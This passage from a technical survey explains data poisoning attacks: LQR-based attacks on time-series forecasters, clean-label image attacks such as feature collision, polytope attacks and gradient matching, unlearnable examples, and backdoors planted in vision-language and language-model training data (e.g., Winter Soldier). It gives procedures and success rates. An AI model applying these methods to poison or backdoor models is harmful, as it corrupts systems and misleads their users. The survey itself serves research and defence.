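xₜ₊₁ = α₀ + Σᵢ αᵢxₜ₊₁₋ᵢ + uₜ + wₜ

where wₜ is random noise and uₜ is the attacker's nudge. The forecaster has its own estimates α̂ᵢ of the weights, which may be slightly wrong, and at time t it predicts

ŷₜ₊₁ = α̂₀ + Σᵢ α̂ᵢxₜ₊₁₋ᵢ

If the attacker wants each of these forecasts to be close to a target y†, the expected cost over a horizon of T steps is

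J = E[ Σₜ (ŷₜ₊₁ − y†ₜ₊₁)² + λ Σₜ uₜ² ]

The first sum covers the forecasts made from time 1 to T − 1, and the second covers the nudges. Chen and Zhu also allow forecasts several steps ahead, each with its own weight, so the attacker can target every forecast of a particular day.

Suppose only the latest value matters, both the real weight a and the forecaster's estimate â are 0.5, and there are no constants. The series starts at x₀ = 2, the attacker wants the forecast made at time 1 to be 1, and λ is 0.25. Noise raises the expected cost by a fixed amount without changing the best nudge, so it can be left out. The next value is x₁ = 1 + u and the forecast is 0.5(1 + u), which gives a cost of

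(0.5(1 + u) − 1)² + 0.25u²

The minimum is at u = 0.5, which raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the cost from 0.25 to 0.125. A nudge of 1 would reach the target exactly, but the cost would be 0.25, the same as with no nudge.

With more steps, the attacker has to consider how each nudge carries over into later values. The problem is then a linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory with an exact solution. The attacker works backward from the horizon. At each time t, the lowest cost still to come is a quadratic function of the current value, pₜx² + qₜx plus a constant. For this one-value series, p and q are zero at time T, and before that

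pₜ = â² + a²λpₜ₊₁/(λ + pₜ₊₁)

qₜ = −2ây† + aλqₜ₊₁/(λ + pₜ₊₁)

The best nudge is

uₜ = −(qₜ₊₁ + 2apₜ₊₁xₜ) / (2(λ + pₜ₊₁))

With one forecast to influence, p₁ is 0.25 and q₁ is −1, so the formula again gives 0.5. If the attacker also wants the following forecast to be 1, p₁ becomes 0.281 and q₁ becomes −1.25, and the best first nudge rises to 0.65. This plan has a total cost of 0.309, compared with 0.320 for choosing the best nudge at each step separately. When the forecaster uses several past values, matrices and vectors replace p and q, but the procedure is the same.

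The difference can be much larger in series that oscillate. Chen and Zhu simulated one in which each value depends on the previous three, and the attacker wanted forecasts with half the usual swing. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 133.9 without an attack, 11.5 under the optimal attack, and 1,492 under the greedy attack, over eleven times the cost of doing nothing. The forecaster gives the latest value a weight of 0.41 and the value two steps earlier a weight of −0.68. The greedy attacker corrects each forecast by changing the latest value, but that change affects the forecast more strongly two steps later, so the attacker then has to make an even larger correction. With these weights, the series eventually grows by about 22 percent per step.

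If the series isn't linear, the attacker can use model predictive control and approximate each plan with a linear one. Chen and Zhu did this with a model of US economic growth based on quarterly figures from 1947 to 1991, trying to bring every forecast of a simulation's final quarter close to 1 percent. Planning reduced the attacker's average loss from 0.000687 to 0.000303, only slightly better than the 0.000323 achieved by a greedy attack. In one run, the planning attacker raised growth in a single quarter by 5.9 percentage points, which no one could do in a real economy.

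They also tested a black-box attacker, who watched another nonlinear series and its forecasts for 17 steps before attacking. The attacker fitted linear models to both and kept updating them during the attack. The average cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker who knew the real series and the forecaster. In the run they show, the forecasts were erratic for about five steps before settling near the target.

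Chen and Zhu call an attack "batch" if the attacker acts once, during or after training, and "sequential" if the attacker acts over time. By that definition, an attacker who edits a known stream all at once carries out a batch attack, even if the learner is online. Chen and Zhu's own attack is sequential, and it isn't data poisoning in the usual sense because it adds nothing to a training set.

Chen and Zhu generalise the attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016), which also leaves the model unchanged, despite the paper's title. The paper assumes a fixed, known forecaster, and its attacker alters the initial values fed into it. This attacker sees all those values before altering any, whereas Chen and Zhu's has to act while the series is still unfolding. In the example, changing the forecaster's input from 1 to 1.5 would raise its forecasts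 for the next three steps from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to 0.75, 0.375 and 0.188. Changing the series itself by the same amount has the same effect on those forecasts, but it also changes the later values of the series, from which the forecaster will make its next predictions.

Either attack would become training-set poisoning if the forecaster later refitted its weights to the altered data. In the example, a forecaster that estimated its weight from x₀ = 2 and the nudged value x₁ = 1.5 would get 0.75 instead of 0.5, even though both values were recorded accurately.

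### Retraining at intervals

When a system retrains at intervals, the attacker can study each new model before sending more samples. An attacker who started with a poor surrogate model can therefore improve it between rounds, which isn't possible when the system trains only once.

Retraining can also weaken a filter. Suppose the nearest-centroid spam filter starts with 100 spam emails that average 4, and rejects any new email that scores more than 4 points above the current average for spam. An attacker who sends 100 emails before a single retraining can give each a score of at most 8, which raises the average to 6. If the filter retrains after every ten emails and recalculates its limit, the attacker can send ten at 8, ten at 8.36 and so on. The 100 emails then raise the average to about 6.7, an increase about a third larger than with a single retraining. This assumes that no genuine spam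 arrives, because genuine spam would pull the average back, as ordinary traffic does in Kloft and Laskov's analysis.

Lagesse and colleagues mention a "boiling frog" approach, in which the attacker puts avoiding detection ahead of doing damage. They also point out that discarding samples that look different works poorly where the data really do change, so a stricter filter isn't an easy defense. Some stream learners adapt only when a detector signals such a change. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes two ways to exploit this. An attacker can set off a false alarm by injecting a false change in a stable period, or slow the learner's adaptation by interfering with a real change.

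Periodic retraining also helps the defender. If the system keeps only recent data, poisoned samples eventually drop out and the attacker has to keep replacing them. An operator who finds poisoned samples in the stored data can delete them and train a new model, which isn't possible if the learner updates continuously and discards its data.

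## Correctly labelled images that mislead a neural network

Correctly labelled images can damage a neural network more than the guarantees for simpler learners suggest. A slightly altered image can keep a loosely correct label but affect training as if it showed something else.

### From pixels to features

A network that classifies images computes its answer in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer is a linear classifier. The numbers that enter the last layer are the image's features. InceptionV3, for instance, turns each photograph into 2,048 features. Training adjusts the earlier layers until images of the same class have similar features, so that the last layer can separate the classes with flat boundaries.

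Small changes to every pixel can add up to a large change in the features. Suppose one feature adds half of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 image and subtracts the other half. If an attacker raises every added value by 8 on the usual 0–255 scale and lowers every subtracted value by 8, the feature rises by 24,576. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only about 440. Real features are more complicated, but an attacker can follow their gradients to find changes that work in much the same way. Researchers call the resulting images adversarial examples and have mostly studied them as a means of evasion, whereas a poisoner puts them in the training set.

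If an altered image of a dog has the features of a particular fish image, the last layer in effect receives that fish image with a false label. If the features match exactly, no last layer can label both images correctly. The guarantees for correctly labelled samples assume that the learner can represent the true rule, so they don't cover a last layer that receives such features.

### Feature collision

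Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, call this a feature collision. The attacker chooses a target t, which is the test image that the model should get wrong, and a base b, which is an image from the class whose label the target should receive. The poisoned image is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the target. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of x and those of the base, so it keeps x looking like the base. A larger β makes the alteration harder to see but leaves the features further from the target's.

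The attacker starts from the base image b and takes a gradient step that brings its features closer to the target's. The attacker then replaces the result x̂ with (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ), where λ is the step size, and repeats both steps. The replacement moves the image part of the way back to the base, a fifth of the way if λβ = 0.25. This method avoids the bilevel problem because the attacker never has to predict the outcome of training. The attacker doesn't need the training set either, but needs the network that computes f. That is realistic if the victim downloads a well-known network and adapts it to a new task (transfer learning).

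In the simplest kind of transfer learning, the victim retrains only the last layer, so f stays fixed. Shafahi and colleagues tested this case on Koh and Liang's task, which was to tell dogs from fish using InceptionV3 and 1,800 training images. They added a single poisoned image, a poisoning rate of 0.056 percent, and repeated the experiment for each of 1,099 test images. Every attack succeeded, compared with 57 percent of Koh and Liang's. The model's median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6 percent, and its accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack still succeeded every time when they limited the change in each colour value to 2 levels out of 255.

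Retraining rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, which put both the poisoned image and the target on the dog side. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 images, so it could always fit the poisoned image's label. With many more images than weights, it might have had to misclassify the poisoned image, and Shafahi and colleagues caution that a perfect success rate isn't possible in general.

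The attack is much harder when the victim retrains every layer, because f then changes as well. Shafahi and colleagues took a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, added one poisoned frog and retrained all the layers. Before retraining, the frog's features matched those of the target, an airplane. Retraining changed the early layers so that the frog's features were again among those of other frogs, while the airplane's stayed among those of other airplanes. The attack relied on a flaw in f, which training on the correctly labelled frog corrected.

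To prevent this, they first blended the target into each base as a faint watermark:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b

Each poisoned image contains a watermark of the target at an opacity γ of 30 percent, so the network can't easily learn features that separate the two. The attack also used many different bases, because separating the target from fifty different altered images is harder than separating it from one. With 50 poisoned images, about 0.1 percent of the training set, the network labelled a chosen bird as a dog in roughly 60 percent of trials. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53 percent with random targets and 70 percent with the airplanes that the network had classified least confidently. Retraining moved the boundary in the last layer by only a fraction of a degree, but it drew the target's features over to the poisoned images' class. In a test on one target, the attack failed without the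 watermark, without the optimisation or with only one base.

The watermark makes it harder to argue that the labels are correct. Shafahi and colleagues consider a 30 percent watermark hard to notice for someone who doesn't know the target, but they concede that some of the poisoned frogs don't look clean. At 50 percent, the airplane is noticeable. Shafahi and colleagues report no test with human labellers.

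### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also fails if the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. Two networks trained on the same images compute different features, so an image that collides with the target in one may be far from it in the other. The attacker can look for an image that collides with the target in many surrogate models at once, but this tends to leave visible traces in the image. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, and almost a whole fish appeared in one of the hook pictures.

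Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space. Suppose there are two features and the target is at (0, 0). Poisoned images at (1, 0) and (1, 1) are close to it, but a boundary can still pass between them and the target. Poisoned images at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) are further away, yet any straight boundary that has both on one side has the target on that side too. Zhu and colleagues prove the general version. Every linear classifier that gives the poisoned images p₁, …, pₖ the same label also gives it to the target if, and only if,

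f(t) = Σⱼ cⱼ f(pⱼ), with cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cⱼ = 1

The attacker minimises the distance between the two sides of this equation, summed over all surrogates. Each surrogate may have its own weights cⱼ, so the poisoned images can surround the target differently in each.

In the experiments, the victim started from a network trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and retrained its last layer on 500 others. The attacker altered five of those 500 (1 percent), all pictures of ships, so that the victim would classify one particular picture of a frog as a ship. No colour value could change by more than 0.1, which is about 25 levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The attacker had 18 surrogate networks of six designs and faced eight victims, two of which had designs not found among the surrogates. Feature collision succeeded less than half the time against every victim, while the polytope attack succeeded nearly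 half the time or more against most of them.

When the victims retrained every layer, the polytope attack almost never worked at first. Zhu and colleagues then applied the same condition to the outputs of several layers, and the success rate rose above 60 percent when the victim had the same design as a surrogate. Attacks still rarely succeeded on GoogLeNet, whose design was quite different from the surrogates'.

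Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bullseye Polytope* that this attack's objective doesn't push the target any further in once it is barely inside the polytope. Suppose that, along one feature, the poisoned images are at −3 and 3. A target at 2.5 satisfies the condition exactly, with weights of about 0.08 and 0.92, but it would fall outside if the victim's network shifted it by just over 0.5 relative to the poisoned images. A target at 0 could shift by up to 3 without falling outside. Bullseye polytope therefore fixes every weight at 1/k, so the attacker only has to match the average of the poisoned images' features to the target's. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of unequal weights, the more unequal ones generally worked worse.

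Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation. With the same five ship images and the same limit on changes, one version of bullseye polytope took 98 minutes, compared with 1,180 for the convex polytope attack. It succeeded 26.75 percentage points more often against victims who retrained every layer, and 7.44 points more often against those who retrained only the last layer. In shorter runs, the success rate was 28 percent with three poisoned images, 42.5 percent with five and 57.75 percent with ten. Raising the limit on changes to each colour value from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the success rate from 4.5 to 40 percent, but raising it further barely helped.

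An attacker may not know exactly which photograph the model will see, so Aghakhani and colleagues also matched the poisoned images to the average features of several photographs of the same car, taken from different angles. Using five photographs instead of one raised the success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50 percent, still with five poisoned images. Knowledge of the training data mattered more. When the surrogates shared no training images with the victim's original network, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20 to 25 percent of the time, and centring the target hardly helped.

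### Looking two steps ahead

A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights, so there is no existing f for the attacker to exploit. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the bilevel problem for this case, but approximated training by just two steps of gradient descent:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇θ L(D ∪ P, θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇θ L(D ∪ P, θ₁)

Here D is the clean data, P the poisoned images, θ the network's weights and α the step size. The attacker computes a loss that measures how far the network with weights θ₂ is from giving the target the false label. The attacker then backpropagates this loss through both steps and adjusts the pixels of P to reduce it.

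MetaPoison uses only two steps, whereas Muñoz-González and colleagues had used between 60 and 200 for deep networks. Numerical errors accumulate over a long calculation, and the victim's training run will differ from the attacker's anyway. MetaPoison therefore averages the gradient over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. After each adjustment of the pixels, every surrogate makes one more pass through the data, and those that finish training start again from new random weights. The poisoned images therefore have to push a network toward the false label at any stage of its training.

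In the experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 of 50,000 training images, or 1 percent. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels and also shift the colours slightly across the whole picture. The network gave the target the attacker's label in 40 to 90 percent of training runs, depending on the classes and the network's design. Feature collision failed at every poisoning rate. Against one design, a single altered dog image, 0.002 percent of the training set, was occasionally enough. When the victim instead fine-tuned an already trained network on CIFAR-10, 25 altered images gave a success rate of 100 percent without a watermark. The features of these images didn't coincide with the target's, so the attack evidently doesn't work by collision.

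Huang and colleagues also uploaded their poisoned images to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trained a model without revealing its design or training method. With 0.5 percent of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15 percent of the time. Poisoned images computed for one known design often worked on others, but swapping the two designs changed how well the attack worked.

The same method can push a target out of its own class. A person might alter their own photographs in a training set so that a face recognition system later fails to identify them. Huang and colleagues simulated this by altering pictures of birds to make networks misclassify one other bird, and all 20 networks did. However, this required altering every bird in the CIFAR-10 training set, a poisoning rate of 10 percent.

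### Gradient matching

MetaPoison takes a lot of computation. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, put it at almost 9,000 epochs of ordinary training for one attack. Their own method doesn't look ahead at all. If the attacker could add the target itself with the false label y′, its gradient would push the weights toward the attacker's goal throughout training. The attacker can't do that with correct labels, but can alter other images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. Let

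g = ∇θ ℓ(θ; t, y′) and h = Σᵢ ∇θ ℓ(θ; pᵢ, yᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the poisoned images and the yᵢ their unchanged labels. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − (g · h)/(‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3). The cosine is 24/25, so B is 0.04. A training step of size 0.01 along −h lowers the target's loss by about 0.24, almost as much as the 0.25 that a step along −g would achieve. If h were (0.4, 0.3), B would be the same, but the step would lower the loss by only 0.024. The poisoned images therefore need both a low B and a large enough share of the total gradient, to which all the clean images also contribute.

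The cosine has the advantage of ignoring length. Gradients change so much in length during training that no set of images could match the target's gradient in both length and direction throughout. For small, narrow networks, however, Geiping and colleagues found that minimising the squared distance between the gradients sometimes worked better.

The target's loss provably falls at every step if the gradient of the whole training set keeps a positive cosine with the gradient of that loss and the steps are short enough. The attacker can't ensure this, because the method matches gradients only at the weights of one trained network, while the victim's weights pass through many other values. In measurements on one network, however, the average cosine in each epoch stayed positive throughout training with the poisoned images, but became negative after an early phase without them.

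The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker picks images from the class whose label the target should receive and adds small random changes.
2. The attacker randomly shifts, crops and sometimes flips each image, as victims usually do during training.
3. The attacker computes B for these versions and adjusts the original images' pixels to reduce it, within the permitted change.
4. After 250 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the attacker starts again from new random changes. The attacker does this eight times and keeps the set of images with the lowest B.

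Step 2 matters when victims shift or flip their images. On CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the images altered by up to 16 levels, it raised the attack's success rate against these victims from 32.5 percent to 91.25 percent. Against victims who didn't shift or flip their images, the attack always succeeded, even without this step.

Under similar conditions, gradient matching succeeded 90 percent of the time against ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5 percent of the time, bullseye polytope 3.75 percent and feature collision 1.25 percent. Against a six-layer network, with changes of up to 32 levels, feature collision succeeded 52.5 percent of the time. It can therefore work on a network trained from scratch, although Huang and colleagues had never seen it succeed. Their limit on changes was a quarter as large, which probably explains part of the difference. All these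 rates are imprecise because each comes from only ten targets.

Gradient matching was also the first of these attacks to work on a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 0.05 percent of the training images (about 640) altered by at most 8 levels, ResNet-18 misclassified the target 80 percent of the time. Computing the altered images took less than four hours on a graphics processor, while MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. The attack worked less well against Google's Cloud AutoML, even with 0.1 percent of the images altered by up to 32 levels. The attacker's label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs but came first in only one.

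The three families are still the usual reference points. *SAGE* (2026), for example, uses feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching to represent clean-label targeted attacks. Geiping and colleagues found that outlier filters did little better than guessing against their poisoned images, but the statistical test in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) detected the attack.

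The success rates also depend heavily on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, trying each of the nine false labels in turn. The average success rate was 79 percent, but 59 percent of the attacks worked in all eight training runs, while 17 percent worked in fewer than 40 percent of the runs.

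Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly over the whole course of training. The attack succeeded 47 percent of the time on the airplanes classified correctly most often, and 94 percent of the time on those classified correctly least often. This gap may overstate the effect of the attack, because the clean model already predicted the false label for 1,135 of the study's 9,000 pairs of a target and a false label. Such pairs would count as successes without any poisoning, and the researchers removed them for a later comparison between false labels. A network's confidence at the end of training was a poor guide to how easily an image could be attacked. One group of airplanes that the finished model classified with over 99.9 percent confidence was easy to attack because their predicted labels had been less stable earlier in training.

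### Altering the whole training set

Indiscriminate attacks can also use adversarial examples, but the attack in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) alters every image in the training set. It keeps all the labels. The attacker trains a network on the clean images, fixes its weights, and then changes each image over 250 gradient steps to raise the network's loss as much as possible. Another version pushes each class toward a chosen wrong class, so that all the dogs, say, acquire features of cats. Neither version requires solving the bilevel problem.

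Changes of at most 8 levels lowered the accuracy of a newly trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 94.6 to 6.3 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy only to 90.5 percent, and the best earlier attack lowered it to 19.9 percent. Results were similar when the victim's network had a different design from the attacker's. On ImageNet, pushing each class toward another one with changes of at most 4 levels reduced accuracy from 66.6 to 3.6 percent.

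An accuracy below chance suggests that the network has learned something systematically wrong. Fowl and colleagues argue that it learns to connect the cat features in the altered dogs with the label "dog", so it classifies real cats as dogs. Their experiments support this. The poisoned networks confused the same pairs of classes that the attacker had chosen. They classified 99.99 percent of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.2 percent of the same images before alteration. When the researchers relabelled the altered images with the classes that the attacker's network assigned to them, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.3 to 75.7 percent, even though a human would consider labels such as "cat" for an altered dog wrong.

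This attack works so well because no clean images remain to counteract the false associations. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images stayed clean, the network reached 85.3 percent accuracy, three points more than with those clean images alone. With 80 percent clean, it reached 93.7 percent, less than a point below its accuracy without any poisoning. The altered images were then nearly useless for training but did little harm. An outsider who adds even thousands of such images to a large clean set would therefore achieve almost nothing, whereas a targeted attack can succeed with a few hundred because it only has to change how the network classifies one image.

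The party that can alter everything is usually the owner of the data. A social media company could treat all its users' photographs before displaying them, so that nobody who scrapes them can train a good model on them. The treatment only has to make those photographs useless for training, so it hasn't failed if a scraper has clean images from elsewhere. The owner also doesn't have to treat every class. When Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of certain people in a face dataset, a recognition system's accuracy on those people fell from 86 to 8 percent.

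Researchers now often call such images unlearnable examples. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) still describes altering the entire training set as the standard setting. When its method altered only some classes, accuracy on those classes fell to nearly zero, while the others were largely unaffected. When it altered a random share of the images, the model mostly performed about as well as one trained on only the unaltered images. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) produces the changes with linear classifiers instead of a deep network. It builds on the idea that the changes act as shortcuts, patterns so easy to connect with the labels that the network relies on them instead of the contents of the picture.

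A scraper can respond with adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the training images to make them harder to classify. This restored accuracy to 83 percent for a model trained on Fowl and colleagues' images. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a method that limited a model's accuracy to 74.5 percent under adversarial training, 21.5 percent lower than with the original images.

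### Vision-language and text models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, contain an image network that an attacker can exploit much as they would a classifier. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes Shadowcast, a 2024 attack that uses this network to compute small changes to training pictures. In one case, the poisoned model confused Donald Trump with Joe Biden. The attack worked on models of different designs and still worked after the images were compressed. Because these models learn whole descriptions, not just names, altered pictures with suitable captions can also lead them to give false answers about ordinary images.

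*DPOison-VL* (2026) applies the idea to a later stage of training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The attacker alters the pictures that accompany some pairs by at most 8 levels, aiming to make the model give a chosen answer about unaltered pictures that weren't in the training set. The paper calls this clean preference poisoning. The experiments use Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models with one to eight billion parameters, and one task reuses Shadowcast's pictures of Trump and Biden.

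Limiting how much each pixel changes doesn't guarantee that people won't notice the changes. *CBV* (2026), which describes a clean-label backdoor attack on vision-language models, points out that earlier methods left visible noisy spots in the background even under strict limits. Its attack uses a diffusion model, which produces realistic images from noise, to make poisoned images that look natural and still fit their original labels.

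Keeping the labels correct usually makes a backdoor weaker. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain why in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*. Suppose an attacker wants a filter to pass hateful posts that contain a certain phrase. With false labels, the attacker can add the phrase to hateful posts and mark them as harmless, which makes the phrase the best predictor of the label. With correct labels, the attacker has to add the phrase to harmless posts. The other words in those posts already predict the label, so the model learns little from the phrase. Correct labels are harder to detect, however, because an inspector would soon spot openly hateful posts marked as harmless. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes the same trade-off between strength and stealth for clean-label backdoors in general.

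An attacker also can't change a word by 3 percent, as they could the colour of a pixel. *Winter Soldier* (2025) works around this in an attack on the pre-training of language models, the stage at which they learn to predict text. The attacker wants the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, without either appearing in the training data. The attacker starts with adjustable probabilities for each token, or piece of a word, and uses gradient matching to tune them until the poisoned text has nearly the same training gradient as the secret prompt and response. The attacker then draws tokens from these probabilities and inserts the resulting text at random places in the training data.

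In a language model's training text, the label at each point is the next token, so the text can't be mislabelled. An inspector can only check whether it looks like something a person would write. Gradient matching alone doesn't ensure that it does, so an attacker who wants the text to pass inspection needs a separate constraint on how it reads.

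## Which samples an attacker picks to alter

An attacker has to decide which samples to alter as well as how to alter them. Gradient matching, for example, optimizes the changes to the pixels, but the attacker can start from any images in the right class. Researchers have studied the choice of samples mostly for backdoor attacks, where every poisoned sample can carry the same trigger. They measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class once the trigger is added. The baseline is random choice, so a method of ranking samples is useful only if it achieves a higher success rate with the same number of poisoned samples.

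### Why hard samples carry more weight

Kirci and Gursoy explained that a text model learns little from a trigger when the rest of a correctly labelled sample already predicts its label. The trigger should therefore work better in samples whose content predicts their label poorly.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Let s be the model's score for an image's content and w the weight it gives the trigger. The probability of the target class is

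p = 1/(1 + e^(−(s + w)))

With the usual loss, −log p, each training step raises w in proportion to the sum of 1 − p over the images with the trigger. At the start of training, when w = 0, an easy image with s = 4 contributes 0.018 to the sum, and a hard one with s = −1 contributes 0.731, about 41 times as much, so three hard images raise w faster than a hundred easy ones.

Hard images also push w higher. The easy image already has a probability of 98 percent without the trigger, but the hard image reaches that level only when w is 5. If the attacker then adds the trigger to a test image from another class with a content score of −4, its total score is 1 and the model assigns it to the target class. The example assumes that content scores stay fixed. A real network can also learn to recognise the hard image's content, which weakens the effect.

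### Making images harder

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each class. Their trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel black-and-white pattern in one corner of the image. When the poisoned images had false labels, about 75 of them (0.15 percent of the training set) were enough for a very successful attack. When they instead added the trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class and changed nothing else, the success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one of the ten classes, even with 1,250 poisoned images (a quarter of the class and 2.5 percent of the training set).

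They then made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger, using two methods. The first relies on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. The attacker finds a list z₁ that reproduces an image of the target class and a list z₂ that reproduces an image of another class, and generates a picture from

(1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂

With τ = 0.2, the image lies a fifth of the way toward the wrong class. The second method turns each image into an adversarial example for a separately trained classifier. Turner and colleagues limited the perturbation's total length to 300 on the 0–255 scale, or about 5 levels per colour value if the change is spread evenly.

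With 75 perturbed images, the success rate exceeded 50 percent for half of the classes. Larger changes worked better but made the labels less believable, so the researchers chose limits at which they judged that every image they inspected still matched its label. The labels are therefore correct in the loose sense. Accuracy on clean images fell noticeably only when the attacker altered the whole class, because the model then relied so heavily on the trigger that it misclassified every clean image of that class.

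Turner and colleagues also measured the loss on poisoned images during training. The loss was low with the trigger but stayed high when they removed it, so the model had evidently learned the trigger instead of the rest of the image.

The attack's success also depends on why an image is hard to classify. Perturbed images worked better than interpolated ones, which tend to be blurry. A little random noise helped the attack, but a lot ruined it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a model needs only a weak link to the trigger when the image shows nothing clear, but a strong one when it contains features of a wrong class. The simple model is consistent with this explanation, since a blurred image with s = 0 reaches 98 percent at w = 4, which would bring the test image with s = −4 only to the decision boundary.

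### Ranking samples by forgetting

An attacker can also look for samples that are already hard for the model. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) ranks samples by how often the model forgets them, meaning that its prediction matches a sample's label at one point in training but not at the next. In one run on CIFAR-10, the model never forgot 66.1 percent of the poisoned samples, forgot 17.0 percent once and forgot 16.9 percent at least twice. Removing the least-forgotten 40 percent barely lowered the attack's success rate, while removing samples at random lowered it even when few were removed.

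This ranking covers only the samples that carry the trigger during that run. Adding the trigger to many more samples doesn't help, because the model then learns it so quickly that it forgets hardly any of the extra ones. Xia and colleagues therefore repeat the search:

1. The attacker adds the trigger to a random pool of samples and gives them the target label.
2. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and the pool, counting forgetting events.
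3. The attacker discards the half of the pool with the fewest events and refills it at random.
4. The attacker returns to step 2, for ten rounds in all.

On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 47 to 75 percent as many selected samples as random ones to reach the same success rate. At an equal budget the gain was modest, because random choice already worked well. With 500 poisoned samples, one for every hundred clean ones, the success rate was 92.1 percent with selection and 87.6 percent when the researchers replaced the whole pool every round, which amounts to random choice. The main comparison was between the best of 3 searches and the best of 30 random sets, which took the same computing time. It therefore shows what an attacker with time to spare can achieve, and a single random set would often do worse.

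The attacker in this study needs the training set and has to train ten models. The attack also isn't label-preserving, since the samples come from all classes and receive the target label. When the target was "truck", the search selected more cars than any other class. But random samples with the same mix of classes did no better than ordinary random ones, so the search's advantage came from the individual images it selected.

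*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) links efficient samples to low curvature of the loss, meaning that the loss changes smoothly around them. It adds a curvature-based preselection step to the same search.

### The same budget with correct labels

Selection matters more when the labels stay correct, because most images in the target class are easy. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, compared several rankings on CIFAR-10. The attacker altered 500 images of one class, 1 percent of the training set, and left their labels alone. The triggers were a small patch, a second picture blended faintly into the whole image, and a reduction in the number of shades of blue. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

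| How the attacker picks the 500 images | Patch | Blended picture | Fewer shades of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.2 | 53.4 | 1.4 |
| Highest loss | 52.7 | 59.4 | 28.0 |
| Largest gradient | 52.6 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| Most forgetting events | 71.7 | 71.1 | 74.4 |
| Best ranking by Wu and colleagues | 82.1 | 84.9 | 82.5 |

The method in the last row considers both how often the model mislabels an image and which wrong labels it gives, favouring images with a variety of wrong labels. This preference is plausible because the trigger eventually has to override the features of every other class. However, the best weighting of the two factors depends on the trigger, and the table shows the best result from four weightings for each trigger, so it slightly overstates the method's performance.

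Small differences in the table mean little, because elsewhere the same study reports a lower success rate, 20.5 percent, for random choice with the patch at the same poisoning rate. For the patch and the blue shades, forgetting counts beat random choice by much more than that variation.

The gap between random choice and choice by forgetting counts narrows as the attacker alters more of the class, because a larger random sample includes more of the hard images anyway. Wu and colleagues altered either 100 or 250 of the 500 training images in one CIFAR-100 class. With 100 altered images and the patch trigger, the attack succeeded 7.5 percent of the time when the images were chosen at random and 59.4 percent when they were chosen by forgetting counts. With 250, the rates were 51.5 and 79.7 percent.

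### An attacker who sees only one class

These rankings require a surrogate model trained on all the classes. Someone who supplies only part of a dataset can't train one. A user of a face recognition system, for instance, may provide only their own photographs. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who has the images of the target class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's network.

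The first method requires no training. The attacker runs the images through a publicly available network and compares their features. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature lists, and an image's score is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the class. The attacker adds the trigger to the images with the highest scores, which are the least typical of the class. These scores correlate only moderately, at 0.50, with a standard measure of hardness that requires data from all the classes, but adding the trigger to these images still works well.

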